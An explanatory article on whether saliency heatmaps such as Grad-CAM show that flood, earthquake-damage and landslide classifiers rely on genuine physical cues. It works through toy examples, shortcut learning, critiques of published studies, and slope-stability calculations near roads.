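# Do heatmaps on roads and rivers show that a disaster classifier uses real physical cues?

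## What a heatmap shows, and why a highlighted river is ambiguous

A disaster classifier is a model that assigns a photograph, or a building in it, to a type of disaster or a level of damage. Researchers build these models for pictures from drones, aircraft and satellites because, after a flood or an earthquake, the pictures arrive faster than people can sort them. Most of the models are neural networks, and nobody can tell what an answer is based on just by reading a network's internal numbers. Papers on disaster classifiers therefore often include heatmaps. A heatmap, or saliency map, is laid over the photograph and marks, usually in warm colours, the regions that an explanation method rates as important to the model's output.

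Suppose a classifier correctly labels an aerial photograph "flood", and the heatmap covers the river. The model may have learned to recognise floodwater, or it may have learned to recognise rivers, which are also there on dry days. The heatmap fits both explanations. The medical review *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* warns that people have to interpret a saliency map themselves, and that they tend to favour an interpretation that confirms what they already believe. For the developers of a new model, that will usually be the interpretation that makes the model look good.

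Published papers regularly treat heat on a river as evidence that a model recognizes flooding. *Enhancing Few-Shot Classification of Benchmark and Disaster Imagery with ABHFA-Net* (2025), which covers learning disaster categories from a few examples, says its model highlights the "key flood regions" of a photograph. Banerjee and Daou (2026), in *Explainable Flood Segmentation on Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery*, trained networks to separate flooded land from permanent water in satellite radar images. (Their networks label every pixel, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole image, but the heatmaps raise the same problem.) In a scene from the 2016 monsoon floods in Assam, India, the heat for one network closely followed a river's meanders, and they took this to demonstrate that the network identifies flood-relevant features. Yet they also explain that flooded land and permanent water look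 much alike to radar, and the network's flood map for this scene traced the curving channels but missed a large flooded plain in the lower left. A network that responded to channel-shaped water would do the same. In a second scene from Assam, the heat was strongest where two channels met, and they blamed it for a large patch of predicted flood that was absent from the reference map. They therefore treated heat on a channel as a sign of competence in one image and as the source of an error in the other, and the difference between the two cases came from the reference map.

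### From photograph to label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. *Deep-Learning-Based Aerial Image Classification for Emergency Response Applications Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Kyrkou and Theocharides, 2019) describes a classifier small enough to run on board a drone. It takes an image of 240 by 240 pixels and gives a score to each of five classes: fire or smoke, flood, collapsed building or rubble, traffic accident, and normal. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. Each training image has a label for the whole picture but no outline of the flood or the rubble. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels, and the network can learn any pattern that improves the fit.

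The network is convolutional, which means it slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products, so the result is large where the local pattern matches the filter. The results, arranged by position, form a grid called a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, and so on through the network.

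Li, Caragea and colleagues (2018) trained a network to sort photographs into "damage" and "no damage" in *Localizing and Quantifying Damage in Social Media Images*. They describe the layers as detectors of edges, corners and textures, each more abstract than the one before. Between some layers, pooling steps halve the width and height of the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The last convolutional layer holds 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells each. One map might have high values wherever the image contains brown ripples, another wherever a straight edge crosses vegetation. The network learns these roles during training. The remaining layers combine the 512 maps into the class scores.

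### Grad-CAM, step by step

Most of the flood heatmaps in this literature come from Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced. The method starts from the score of one class and works back to the last convolutional layer. Write $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before the softmax, $A^k$ for feature map number $k$, $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the map. For every cell, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score, that is, the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. The average of these gradients over the map is the weight of map $k$:

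$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that more of whatever this map responds to would raise the flood score. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the products cell by cell, and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image. When they left it out, the error in locating objects on a standard benchmark rose from about 60 to 75 per cent. But with ReLU, the heatmap does not show evidence against a class. If a stretch of dry bank lowers the flood score, the flood heatmap is blank there, as it is over a patch that has no influence.

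The heatmap has the same dimensions as the feature maps, often 14 by 14 cells. Software enlarges it to fit the photograph by interpolation, which smooths the transitions between neighbouring cells but adds no information. If the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. At half a metre per pixel, that block is eight metres wide, enough to hold a country road with both its verges and the ditch. Each cell's value also depends on an area well beyond its block, because every layer gathers input from around each position. A red patch over a road could therefore mean that the decision relied on the asphalt, on mud along its edge, or on a scar in the slope just above. Thin objects can also be missing from the heatmap altogether. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture of bicycles that the method failed to highlight, and they suspect the coarse grid was the cause.

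A second loss of detail matters more for the two readers. At each of the 196 positions, the network of Li and colleagues has 512 values, one per feature map, and the weighted sum combines them into a single number. The heatmap therefore can't show whether that number came from a map for brown ripples or a map for smooth dark surfaces. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their leading example. They write that the heatmap easily locates the cat but leaves unclear why the network calls it a "tiger cat" in particular. They addressed this by multiplying the heatmap by a finer picture of pixel-level gradients, which brought out the stripes. It is less obvious what detail would be as useful for a river, because a finer overlay would trace banks and ripples, which a river within its banks also has.

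### Two models with one heatmap

An invented example shows exactly what is lost. Two models each have a single 2 by 2 feature map. Each model multiplies the mean of its map by a weight of 1 and raises a flood alarm if the score exceeds 1. Model A's map responds to any water, while model B's responds only to muddy water outside a channel.

The first photograph shows a river that has burst its banks and covered the left half of the frame with brown water, while the right half is dry. Read row by row, A's map is 4, 0, 4, 0. B's map is the same because the water on the left is muddy and outside a channel. Both models score (4 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2 and correctly raise the alarm.

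Grad-CAM now produces the same heatmap for both. The mean multiplies each cell by 1/4, so every gradient is 1/4, and so is their average, which is the map's weight. Multiplying the map by that weight gives 1, 0, 1, 0. Plotting software usually rescales the highest value to full red, which removes the factor of 1/4 anyway. Both overlays are red on the left and blank on the right.

The second photograph shows the same river on a calm day, with clear water inside its channel, again on the left.

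| Photograph | Map of model A | Score of A | Map of model B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River over its banks | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 2 (alarm) | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 2 (alarm) |
| Calm river | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 2 (false alarm) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (no alarm) |

The heatmap of the flood showed where the decisive region was, but not which property of that region the model used. Testing the model on the calm river answered that question from the scores alone.

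The example uses a small version of a common architecture, in which the network averages its last feature maps and takes a weighted sum of the averages. For such networks, Grad-CAM reduces, up to a constant, to an older method called class activation mapping. *MCANet* (2025) includes class activation maps for two of the networks it compares on drone images of hurricane damage. One of the two misjudged how badly buildings were damaged, giving a strong response for "minor damage" in a photograph that contained severely damaged buildings but none with minor damage.

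Networks with hundreds of feature maps will seldom produce identical heatmaps while using different properties, but readers judge heatmaps by eye, and two red smears along the same river look alike. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates age from faces. The heatmaps for three portraits all highlighted the eye region, although the predicted ages ranged from early childhood to over sixty. According to the paper's analysis, the network had used large irises and round eyes for the child, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest face.

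They reached these findings by splitting the heatmap up. Their method passes the credit for a prediction back through one feature map at a time, and shows the example images in which each map contributed most. A person then looks at the examples and names the map, for instance "red spot" or "black eyes", so some interpretation remains, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a network that outlines floodwater in drone images. The concepts behind its flood predictions were mainly colours of water, and floods close to vegetation, roads or housing. These concepts are much more informative than a red patch, but the paper omits the example images for lack of space, and without them it is hard to judge how much the roads themselves mattered.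 The paper does include an example from a companion network that detects cars. That network had mistaken a window in a roof for a white car, and the analysis traced the mistake to a feature for the side windows of white vehicles.

A plain heatmap can still reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it scored only 82 per cent on a more balanced test. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the set, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. The heatmaps could expose the fault because the face, the unwanted cue, is in a different part of the picture from the proper evidence, such as the white coat and stethoscope. A flood heatmap can likewise expose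 a fault if it highlights a news channel's logo in the corner. If it highlights the river, it can't show which of the two the classifier used, because the suspected cue and the proper evidence occupy the same cells.

### Direct evidence, context and shortcuts

Model A relies on a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on the standard benchmark but fails under different conditions. The paper's examples include networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the X-ray, and did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

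Geirhos and colleagues also explain why ordinary testing misses such rules. In a toy experiment, they trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Training and test images usually come from a random split of one collection, and on such a test set all three rules score equally well. The network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing only when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, which showed that it had relied on position.

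The same holds for the two flood models. A and B both score 100 per cent on 100 photographs of floods and 100 of dry farmland. Replacing ten of the farmland photographs with photographs of calm rivers lowers A's score to 95 per cent, which most readers would still consider good, and leaves B's unchanged. A larger collection of the same kind would not help either, because systematic biases persist even in very large datasets, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

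Whether a highlighted road or river is a concern depends on its role. Below, "context" means everything in an image other than direct evidence of the disaster. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Road | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | Visible traces of the disaster itself | Landslide debris lies across the carriageway | Brown water covers the fields beyond the bank |
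| Causal context | Context that makes the disaster more likely without showing that it has happened | A road cut has steepened the slope above it | A river bends past low-lying houses |
| Spurious cue | Context that predicts the label only because of how people collected or distributed the data | Surveyors photographed landslides from roads and stable slopes from elsewhere | The flood pictures come from river towns, the normal ones from dry suburbs |
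| Shortcut | A decision rule that relies on a cue which works on the benchmark and fails where cue and label part | Any road on a steep slope counts as a landslide | Any river counts as a flood |

The first three terms describe what is in the picture and how it relates to the disaster, while "shortcut" describes how a model uses it. Relying on causal context can therefore be a shortcut, depending on the task. A road cut makes a landslide more likely, so it would be sensible to use in a map of future risk. But a model that is supposed to report which slopes have already failed takes a shortcut if it relies on the road cut, because most road cuts are intact on any given day. A heatmap that highlights the road could still reflect a shortcut, even though roads and landslides are physically linked.

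"Causal" can also mislead in another way. Water caused model A's alarm on the calm river, in the plain sense that without the water there would have been no alarm, and a heatmap that marks the water is faithful to the model. It does not follow that the water was a flood. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of a field with the same difficulty, warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when an overlay happens to agree with clinical intuition. Heatmaps in that field can light up surgical staples and pen marks, which a doctor will notice. An overlay on the tumour itself invites no such second look, and the river is in the position of the tumour. (Heatmaps can also be wrong about the model, a separate problem that experiments with planted cues bring out.)

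Geirhos and colleagues propose not crediting a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation, a rule they adapt from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice on animal behaviour. For the flooded valley, this puts the burden of proof on the reader who thinks the model understands floods. The other reader could still be wrong, because model B did understand floods and produced the same overlay as model A.

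Sometimes a building's surroundings are part of what defines its damage label. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, point out that the damage scale of a widely used satellite dataset counts a building as damaged if water surrounds it, even if the building shows no other damage. With such labels, a correct model should produce heat on the water around a house.

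## Flood photographs from the air: heatmaps on water and buildings

Researchers who publish a flood heatmap often claim only that it highlights the right area. In their 2019 paper, Kyrkou and Theocharides, who built the five-class drone classifier, also proposed a rule that their network might follow. The paper is worth examining because such a rule can be tested on other photographs and possibly disproved.

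The researchers had to collect their own pictures because they knew of no widely used public dataset for the task. Their collection, AIDER (Aerial Image Dataset for Emergency Response), contained 370 images of floods, 320 of fire or smoke, 320 of collapsed buildings or rubble, 335 of traffic accidents and 1,200 normal ones. The pictures came from image searches, YouTube, news agency websites, existing collections of aerial images and their own drone. They made the normal class the largest to imitate real conditions.

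Their network, ERNet, has only 16 filters in its first layer and up to 256 in later ones, and takes up 0.3 megabytes. VGG16, the most accurate of the larger networks in the comparison, takes up 59 megabytes. ERNet's accuracy averaged 90.1 per cent across the five classes, and VGG16's averaged 91.9. The researchers averaged by class so that the normal class would not dominate. On a small computer attached to the drone, ERNet processed about nine images per second.

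During training, every batch held equal numbers of images from the five classes, and the researchers randomly rotated, cropped, blurred and recoloured some of them. Recolouring makes a network less likely to depend on one shade of brown. But none of these changes adds a river to an image of a normal street or removes the houses from an image of a flood, so the images kept their original combinations of objects.

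### One heatmap and the rule behind it

To see what ERNet had learned, Kyrkou and Theocharides applied Grad-CAM to four photographs that it had classified correctly, one for each type of emergency. The heatmaps highlighted the demolished side of a collapsed building and the red-orange glow of a forest fire. They found the flood example harder to interpret, but wrote that the network seems to infer a flood first from the water and then from the buildings, which indicate a flooded area rather than, for example, a river. They were less cautious in the caption, where they wrote that "in all cases" the visualization shows the network focusing on important cues.

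A Grad-CAM heatmap can't show whether the classifier uses the water or the buildings first, because Grad-CAM adds up all the weighted feature maps in one step and keeps no record of order. It also can't show that the buildings distinguish a flood from a river, because that depends on how the classifier responds to a different photograph, one with a river and no buildings.

Suppose a network computes its flood score by adding 2 points for water and 1 point for buildings, and labels an image "flood" if this score is higher than a constant "normal" score. A flooded town gets 3 points, and a river with no buildings gets 2. If the normal score is 2.5, the buildings decide whether the network labels an image of water a flood, as Kyrkou and Theocharides supposed. If the normal score is 1.5, the network labels any image with water a flood, and the buildings make no difference. The heatmap for the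 flooded town is the same in both cases, with strong heat on the water and weaker heat on the houses, because Grad-CAM uses only the flood score.

A more serious problem is that even a network that followed the supposed rule would mistake a riverside town on a dry day for a flood, because the town also has water and buildings and so gets 3 points. The rule would itself be a shortcut, which works as long as few of the normal photographs show towns with water in them. A reliable rule would have to respond to water where it doesn't belong, such as across a street or halfway up a front door, but a heatmap could highlight water and buildings under either rule.

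### What the normal photographs would have to contain

The 1,200 normal photographs determine whether training favoured the better rule, because training penalises a rule only if it gives wrong answers on some of the training photographs. At least three poor rules would put heat on water and buildings in a picture of a flooded town.

| Rule that ERNet might have learned | Why the heat would fall on water and buildings | Normal photographs that would penalise the rule |
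|---|---|---|
| Any water together with any building | Both add to the flood score | Canals, harbours and rivers in ordinary towns |
| A riverside town | A river and low roofs identify such a town | The same towns on dry days |
| News-style framing | In a slanted view from a helicopter, walls are visible as well as roofs, and the water reflects the sky | Slanted news pictures of towns where nothing has happened |

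Kyrkou and Theocharides don't say what the normal images show. They also don't break down the collection's sources by class, so a reader can't tell whether the flood images came mainly from the news and the normal ones from somewhere else. On this information, all three rules remain possible.

AIDER's normal images may be easier to classify than those in other collections. In *Enhancing Few-Shot Classification of Disaster Imagery with ABHFA-Net*, Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier on a public version of AIDER, with 526 flood images and 4,390 normal ones, and on two other collections, CDD and MEDIC, where accuracy was lower. They attributed the lower accuracy partly to non-disaster images that are more varied than AIDER's and look more like disasters. The classifier recognised only 65 per cent of the normal images from CDD and 40 per cent of those from MEDIC. It confused orange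 light with fire, and a peeling surface with damaged infrastructure. Lee and colleagues did not count rivers or harbours in the normal images. But if AIDER's normal class is easier, it is less likely to contain many of the ordinary riverside towns that ERNet would have misclassified under its supposed rule.

Variety alone would not be enough, as CDD illustrates. In *Explainable social media disaster image classification using a lightweight attention-based deep learning*, Taranath and Mara (2026) trained a small network, LEAD-Net, on this collection. They used twelve classes, four of them without damage: sea, streets with buildings, forest with wildlife, and people. Judging by the names, the sea class supplies water without buildings and the street class supplies buildings without water, so a network could do well on this data by answering "water disaster" whenever both are present. LEAD-Net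 recognised 92 per cent of the water disasters in the test set and 99 per cent of the images in each of the sea and street classes. We would expect these results from a good flood detector, but also from a network that only detects water next to buildings.

ERNet's overall accuracy can't show whether it relies on this shortcut either, because a few mistakes on riverside towns would barely lower it, just as a few calm rivers barely lowered model A's score. If five of the roughly 240 normal test images show riverside towns and ERNet classifies all five as flooded, its average accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Running ERNet on a few dozen photographs of unflooded riverside towns would have tested for the shortcut directly. A fuller test would compare four groups of photographs, covering each combination of flood or no flood and river or no river.

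### Locating water is not detecting a flood

In *Damage Estimation and Localization from Sparse Aerial Imagery*, García Franceschini, Liu and Amin (2021) turned heatmaps into flood maps. Their photographs came from the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force whose crews take pictures with handheld cameras from small aircraft after disasters. Online workers had labelled the pictures, and an image counted as a flood if at least two workers had marked it as "flooding/water damage".

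The researchers trained a network on these labels and computed a class activation map, a predecessor of Grad-CAM, for each new picture. They drew polygons around every part of the map with a value of zero or more. They then matched overlapping photographs to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and locate each polygon on the ground.

The researchers tested the system on the 2016 floods in East Baton Rouge, Louisiana, where the official estimate put 44 per cent of the parish under water. Of 1,615 photographs, 243 passed every step. Inside the parish, 88 per cent of the polygons' area lay within the official flood zone, compared with 80 per cent when the researchers counted all the ground visible in each flood photograph. The heatmaps therefore made the flood map more precise. This is much better evidence than a glance at a few overlays, because the researchers checked the heatmaps against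 the official flood zone, which is information from outside the network.

In an appendix, García Franceschini and colleagues write that the maps give a decent coarse estimate of the extent of water, but that flooding is "slightly more complicated". In one picture, the top of the polygon seems to follow just a shoreline. In many pictures with large bodies of water, the polygon includes the horizon. They suggest this is because floods usually cover a large area, so a photograph wide enough to include the horizon may be more likely to show one. If they are right, the horizon is a spurious cue that comes from how photographers frame big floods.

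The 88 per cent figure hardly reflects this fault. The researchers' method can't place a picture with a visible horizon on the map, so they filtered out such pictures before the comparison. This also removed the photographs in which the network's mistake was easiest to see.

The comparison also can't distinguish a flood detector from a water detector. All the photographs were taken just after the flood, when much of the water in view was floodwater. A river that has burst its banks lies inside its own flood zone, so a polygon on the normal channel would probably count as correct. The same polygon would be a false alarm on a dry day, but the test included no dry-day flights.

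A flood is water on land that is normally dry, but a single photograph shows only where the water was when it was taken. The photograph may contain clues that the land is normally dry, such as a road that disappears into the water or a line of fence posts sticking out of it. But from an aircraft, a brown lake with houses on its shore can look much like a flooded field with houses at its edge, and even a perfect outline of the water would not be enough to distinguish them.

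A map of permanent water supplies part of the missing information by marking the lakes and rivers that are there all year. García Franceschini and colleagues had already located their polygons on the ground, so they could have subtracted the permanent water from them. Suppose photographs from a flight show 10 square kilometres of water, and the map shows that a lake covers 4 of them. The other 6 are probably flooded. On a dry day, photographs from the same flight would show only the lake, and the subtraction would leave nothing. Without the map, the system would report at least 4 square kilometres of flooding on every flight.

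Subtracting mapped water from the flood prediction can still leave errors. If a lake's polygon is 50 metres out of place, a strip of false flooding appears along the shore, and a pond that fills every spring may be missing from the map and so be counted as flooding. Subtraction also changes only the final result, not how the network responds to water, so the heatmaps look the same with or without it.

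### What an earlier photograph adds

An earlier photograph of the same place can show things that no water map records. Yang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperlocal disaster damage assessment using bi-temporal street-view imagery and pre-trained vision models*, illustrate this with street-view pictures. Pictures taken after a hurricane show what looks like undisturbed open ground where earlier pictures show buildings. A heatmap on the later picture could at best highlight an empty plot. For a flood, the equivalent earlier picture would show the river at its usual level.

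The researchers collected 2,249 pairs of pictures from Horseshoe Beach, a small town in Florida, and sorted the later picture in each pair into mild, moderate or severe damage. With only the later pictures, the best of four networks reached an accuracy of 72.2 per cent. The best network that received both pictures reached 77.1 per cent. It extracted features from each picture separately and learned how much weight to give each. Yang and colleagues' abstract reports a larger gain, from 66.1 to 77.1 per cent, but the 66.1 comes from a network that also received both pictures, stacked into one input. That network did worse than all four that had only the later picture. The earlier picture is therefore useful, but much depends on how the network combines it with the later one.

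Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how earlier photographs can create a new shortcut. They added the earlier photographs to the training data as a fourth class, "no damage", instead of pairing them with the later ones. The networks recognised this class almost perfectly. But all the earlier photographs dated from 29 August 2023 and all the later ones from 17 October 2024, so the networks could have told them apart by any difference between the two days, such as the light or the vegetation. The researchers sensibly judged these networks by the other three classes, so that the easy one would not inflate the result. Adding calm rivers to a flood dataset creates the same problem if the pictures all come from one earlier flight, because the network may learn to recognise the flight instead of the calm water.

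The pictures in each pair were also taken more than thirteen months apart, so they may show losses that the hurricane did not cause, such as a house its owner demolished in the meantime. The researchers acknowledge that their earlier pictures may not represent the town as it was just before the storm.

### Heatmaps as confirmation in 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues also used Grad-CAM and conclude that it "confirms" that the more accurate models focus better on damage. They base this on inspecting the heatmaps by eye, mainly for three scenes, one for each level of damage. They measured the classifiers' accuracy but did not test the heatmaps, for example by covering a highlighted pile of debris to see whether the prediction changed.

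The researchers compare the heatmap of a network given only later pictures with those of networks also given earlier ones, but the networks also differ in architecture, which can change a heatmap by itself. Some of the heat fell on the sky, which the researchers attribute to lighting, weather and camera angle. They may be right, but if heat on debris confirms that the network works and heat on the sky is a side effect of those conditions, it is hard to think of a heatmap that would have counted against the network.

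Lee and colleagues compared the heatmaps of four networks, using one image per disaster class from each collection. In the flood image from AIDER, the water is easiest to see at the bottom, and all four networks highlighted only part of it. The researchers suspect that the greyish water was easy to confuse with grey roofs. They still conclude that their own network highlighted the key visual signature of each disaster in AIDER to a high degree. They also extend their findings from one image per class to all the others.

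The heatmap analysis left out the normal images, although those were the more informative ones. Grad-CAM can produce a flood heatmap for any photograph, including one of a calm river. Heat on that river would at least have raised the suspicion that the network responds to water alone. The paper's own error analysis, which counted wrong answers and used no heatmaps, had already found that normal images caused the most confusion in CDD and MEDIC.

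Lee and colleagues tested the classifier but only inspected its heatmaps. They used FloodNet, a set of drone photographs taken after Hurricane Harvey, and reduced the resolution of the images in steps. Accuracy was 96.3 per cent at 256 by 128 pixels and still 83.7 per cent at 32 by 16, where the whole image has only 512 pixels and a house takes up very few of them. The classifier had to grade the severity of the disaster, and the researchers had derived the grades from the share of pixels that annotators had assigned to the relevant category. A rough estimate of how much of the picture is water may therefore have been enough. The result is encouraging for the use of drones with poor cameras, but it also suggests that the classifier doesn't need the fine details, such as water against a wall, that distinguish a flooded street from a street beside a canal.

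FloodNet would have allowed a better check of the heatmaps, because its annotators marked flooded roads and buildings separately from other water, pixel by pixel. The researchers could have measured how much of the heat fell on each category, but they used the annotations only to derive the grades. They mention fuller use of the annotations as future work.

For LEAD-Net, Taranath and Mara describe Grad-CAM as "confirming its focus on semantically relevant image regions". Their validation plan includes accuracy, computational efficiency, interpretability and a comparison with other networks, but no test that changes an image. "Semantically relevant" is also a weak standard, because a river is relevant to a flood whether or not it has overflowed.

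### The best case for looking at heatmaps

Heatmaps are most useful when the network has made a mistake. Chachra, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Damage Building Using Real-time Crowdsourced Images and Transfer Learning*, trained a network on about 6,500 photographs to recognise buildings damaged by earthquakes. In a test on new pictures from Twitter, it gave 88 false alarms. These included 37 maps (mostly Google satellite images), 13 distant aerial views, and 15 pictures of things that resemble debris, such as rock piles and leaves. Heatmaps for some of the false alarms highlighted these debris-like textures, which suggested adding more such pictures to the training data.

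A heatmap is much safer to interpret when the network reports a disaster that the photograph doesn't show than when its answer is correct. If the picture contains no damaged building, the heat can't be on one. Likewise, if the network answers "flood" for a photograph of a river on a calm day, the highlighted water can't be floodwater, though the heat may still be imprecise.

Looking at the classifier's apparent mistakes can also uncover errors in the labels. In the Civil Air Patrol collection, three to five workers usually saw each image, and García Franceschini and colleagues note that workers could disagree or click on the wrong answer. If the workers had marked a picture as dry and the heatmap highlighted a row of half-submerged cars, a person checking the overlay would spot the mistake at once. This check can work even if the network doesn't rely on physical cues of flooding, because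 the person makes the final decision.

Chachra and colleagues had better evidence than heatmaps that their network would work elsewhere. They ran it on incoming Twitter images for about 30 hours after the magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Turkey in October 2020. It found 78 per cent of the pictures with damaged buildings, and 95 per cent of the pictures it flagged were correct. The earthquake was a new event, so the network could not have succeeded by memorising particular streets, although it may still have relied on conventions common to news photographs of earthquakes.

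Yet they too read their network's heatmaps generously when its answer was right. For one picture of damaged buildings, they produced a second heatmap, for the class "no damage". It highlighted the sky, which they call correct, but visible sky is no evidence that a building is intact. More sky is visible when a building has collapsed, so a network that associates open sky with "no damage" could misclassify the worst damage.

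## Landslides, where roads and rivers can be causes, look-alikes or artefacts of mapping

A road can help cause a landslide, because builders cut into the hillside and it may later give way. So there is a good physical reason to accept a heatmap that highlights a mountain road. Whether that reason is enough depends on what the model is supposed to output and how people found the landslides in its training data.

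### Has the slope failed, or might it fail?

Landslide detection finds slopes that have already failed, usually in photographs, while susceptibility mapping estimates where slopes are likely to fail. A susceptibility model usually works from a list of measurements for each patch of ground, such as its steepness, rock type and distance to the nearest road. Researchers train it on a record of known landslides, called an inventory.

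Jiang, Ma and Mei, in *Deep Learning for Potential Landslide Identification*, review a task that lies between the two. They define a potential landslide as a slope that shows early signs of instability and could become a landslide after rain or an earthquake. They point out that even a slope with signs of movement may still not fail.

| Task | Question | What a road or river contributes | Better evidence |
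|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Has this slope failed? | Little, because most road cuts and riverbanks are intact | A scar with debris below it |
| Identifying potential landslides | Is this slope becoming unstable? | A reason to look more closely | Cracks, steps in the ground, measured movement |
| Susceptibility mapping | How likely is this slope to fail? | Possibly a lot, if it weakens the slope | Past failures from an equally thorough search everywhere |

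Landslide susceptibility mapping and landslide detection are easy to confuse because both can produce a picture with a red strip along a road. On a susceptibility map, red marks where the model predicts landslides are likely, whereas on a detector's heatmap it marks only what influenced the model's output. A geologist used to susceptibility maps may find the heatmap convincing because they read the red as landslide risk.

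### How a road or a river weakens a slope

Gravity pulls the soil on a slope downhill, while friction and cohesion hold it in place. Engineers divide the resisting force by the driving force and call the result the factor of safety, $F$. The slope slides when $F$ falls below 1. For a thin layer of soil on a long, even slope, the textbook formula is

$$F = \frac{c + (\gamma z\cos^2\beta - u)\tan\varphi}{\gamma z\,\sin\beta\cos\beta}$$

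Here $c$ is the cohesion of the soil, $\gamma$ its weight per cubic metre, $z$ the thickness of the layer, $\beta$ the angle of the slope, $\varphi$ the friction angle of the soil, and $u$ the water pressure at the base of the layer.

A two-metre layer of soil with a weight of 19 kilonewtons per cubic metre, a cohesion of 5 kilopascals and a friction angle of 32 degrees has an $F$ of 1.39 on a dry slope of 30 degrees, so it stays in place. If road builders cut a shelf into the hillside and leave the ground above it at 40 degrees, $F$ drops to 1.01. The true drop can be greater, because the cut also removes the toe of the slope, the ground at its foot that supports the soil above. The formula leaves this out because it assumes an infinitely long slope. Builders may also tip the excavated soil over the downhill edge, where it adds weight.

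Water can do as much harm as the cut. A road collects rain, and without working ditches and culverts, the water drains into the slope below. If it saturates the lower 1.5 metres of soil on the original 30-degree slope, $F$ falls to 0.97 and the slope fails even without a cut.

A river can help cause a landslide by washing soil away from the foot of its bank on the outside of a bend, which steepens the bank and removes its support. But a river below a landslide may not have contributed to it. Debris moves downhill and rivers run along valley floors, so debris often reaches a river even when heavy rain started the landslide near the ridge.

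This is of little use to a detector, because the slope with a factor of safety of 1.01 has not failed. If a wet week lowered that factor below 1, the road in the photograph would look much the same as before.

### Landslides along two highways in Ecuador

Brenning, Schwinn and colleagues (2015), in *Landslide susceptibility near highways is increased by 1 order of magnitude*, measured how strongly roads affect landslides in the Andes of southern Ecuador. They mapped every landslide they could find within 300 metres of two paved highways, an area of 88 square kilometres, and counted 2,185. They used an aerial photograph from 2000 that showed objects a metre across, and several months of fieldwork in 2010. They then compared the starting points of 2,106 of the landslides with 4,177 random points outside the landslides. Half of the landslides started within 25 metres of a highway, while half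 of the random points were within 140 metres of one.

Highways don't cross mountains at random, so some of this difference could have come from the terrain. To account for this, the researchers fitted models that included steepness, elevation, curvature, rainfall, rock type and the area draining into each point. The odds of a landslide (the probability of a landslide divided by the probability of no landslide) were 18 to 21 times as high at 25 metres from a highway as at 200 metres. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was above 13 in every analysis. The effect faded with distance and levelled off at about 150 metres.

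Even such a strong effect would be poor evidence for detection. Suppose that 1 in 100 places at 200 metres from the highway has a landslide, which is odds of 1 to 99. Twenty times these odds, at 25 metres, is 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17 per cent. A detector that reported a landslide at every place 25 metres from the highway would be wrong about five times out of six.

Brenning and colleagues also checked whether they had searched harder near the highways, where most of the fieldwork took place. Only 47 of the landslides they mapped in the field were missing from the aerial photograph. That is about 6 per cent of the 843 they mapped along the highways, far too few to explain a twentyfold difference. They also excluded landslides smaller than 100 square metres, which mappers can easily miss away from a road.

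Scars near the highways may stay visible for longer than those further away, and this possibility is harder to rule out. The highways had existed in their present form since at least the early 1960s, and the researchers suggest that landslides had been accumulating beside them for half a century because slopes there tend to move again before they can recover. They classified 75 per cent of the landslides along the highways as inactive. If a scar near the highway lasted twice as long as one further away, a twentyfold difference in scars would correspond to only a tenfold difference in new landslides. That would still be a large effect, but an inventory made at one time can't directly measure how often slopes fail.

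The size of the effect also differs between regions. Brenning and colleagues cite research that found landslide hazard only about 50 per cent higher near a highway in the Indian Himalayas, and landslides two to three times as common near forest roads in the Oregon Coast Range. A model that had learned the Ecuadorian rule would greatly exaggerate the danger beside the Himalayan highway, so the rule would be a shortcut even though the road would be a genuine cause in both places.

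Distance to a road is only a proxy for what the road has done to the slope. The elevation data for Ecuador had a 10 by 10 metre grid that did not show the highway cuts, so the models could use the distance to the highway, but not the angle of the cut or the state of the drains. During the study period, the government added basic slope stabilisation and drainage to the highway between Loja and Zamora. This did not change the distance from the highway to the slope, so a model relying on distance would have made the same prediction before and after the works.

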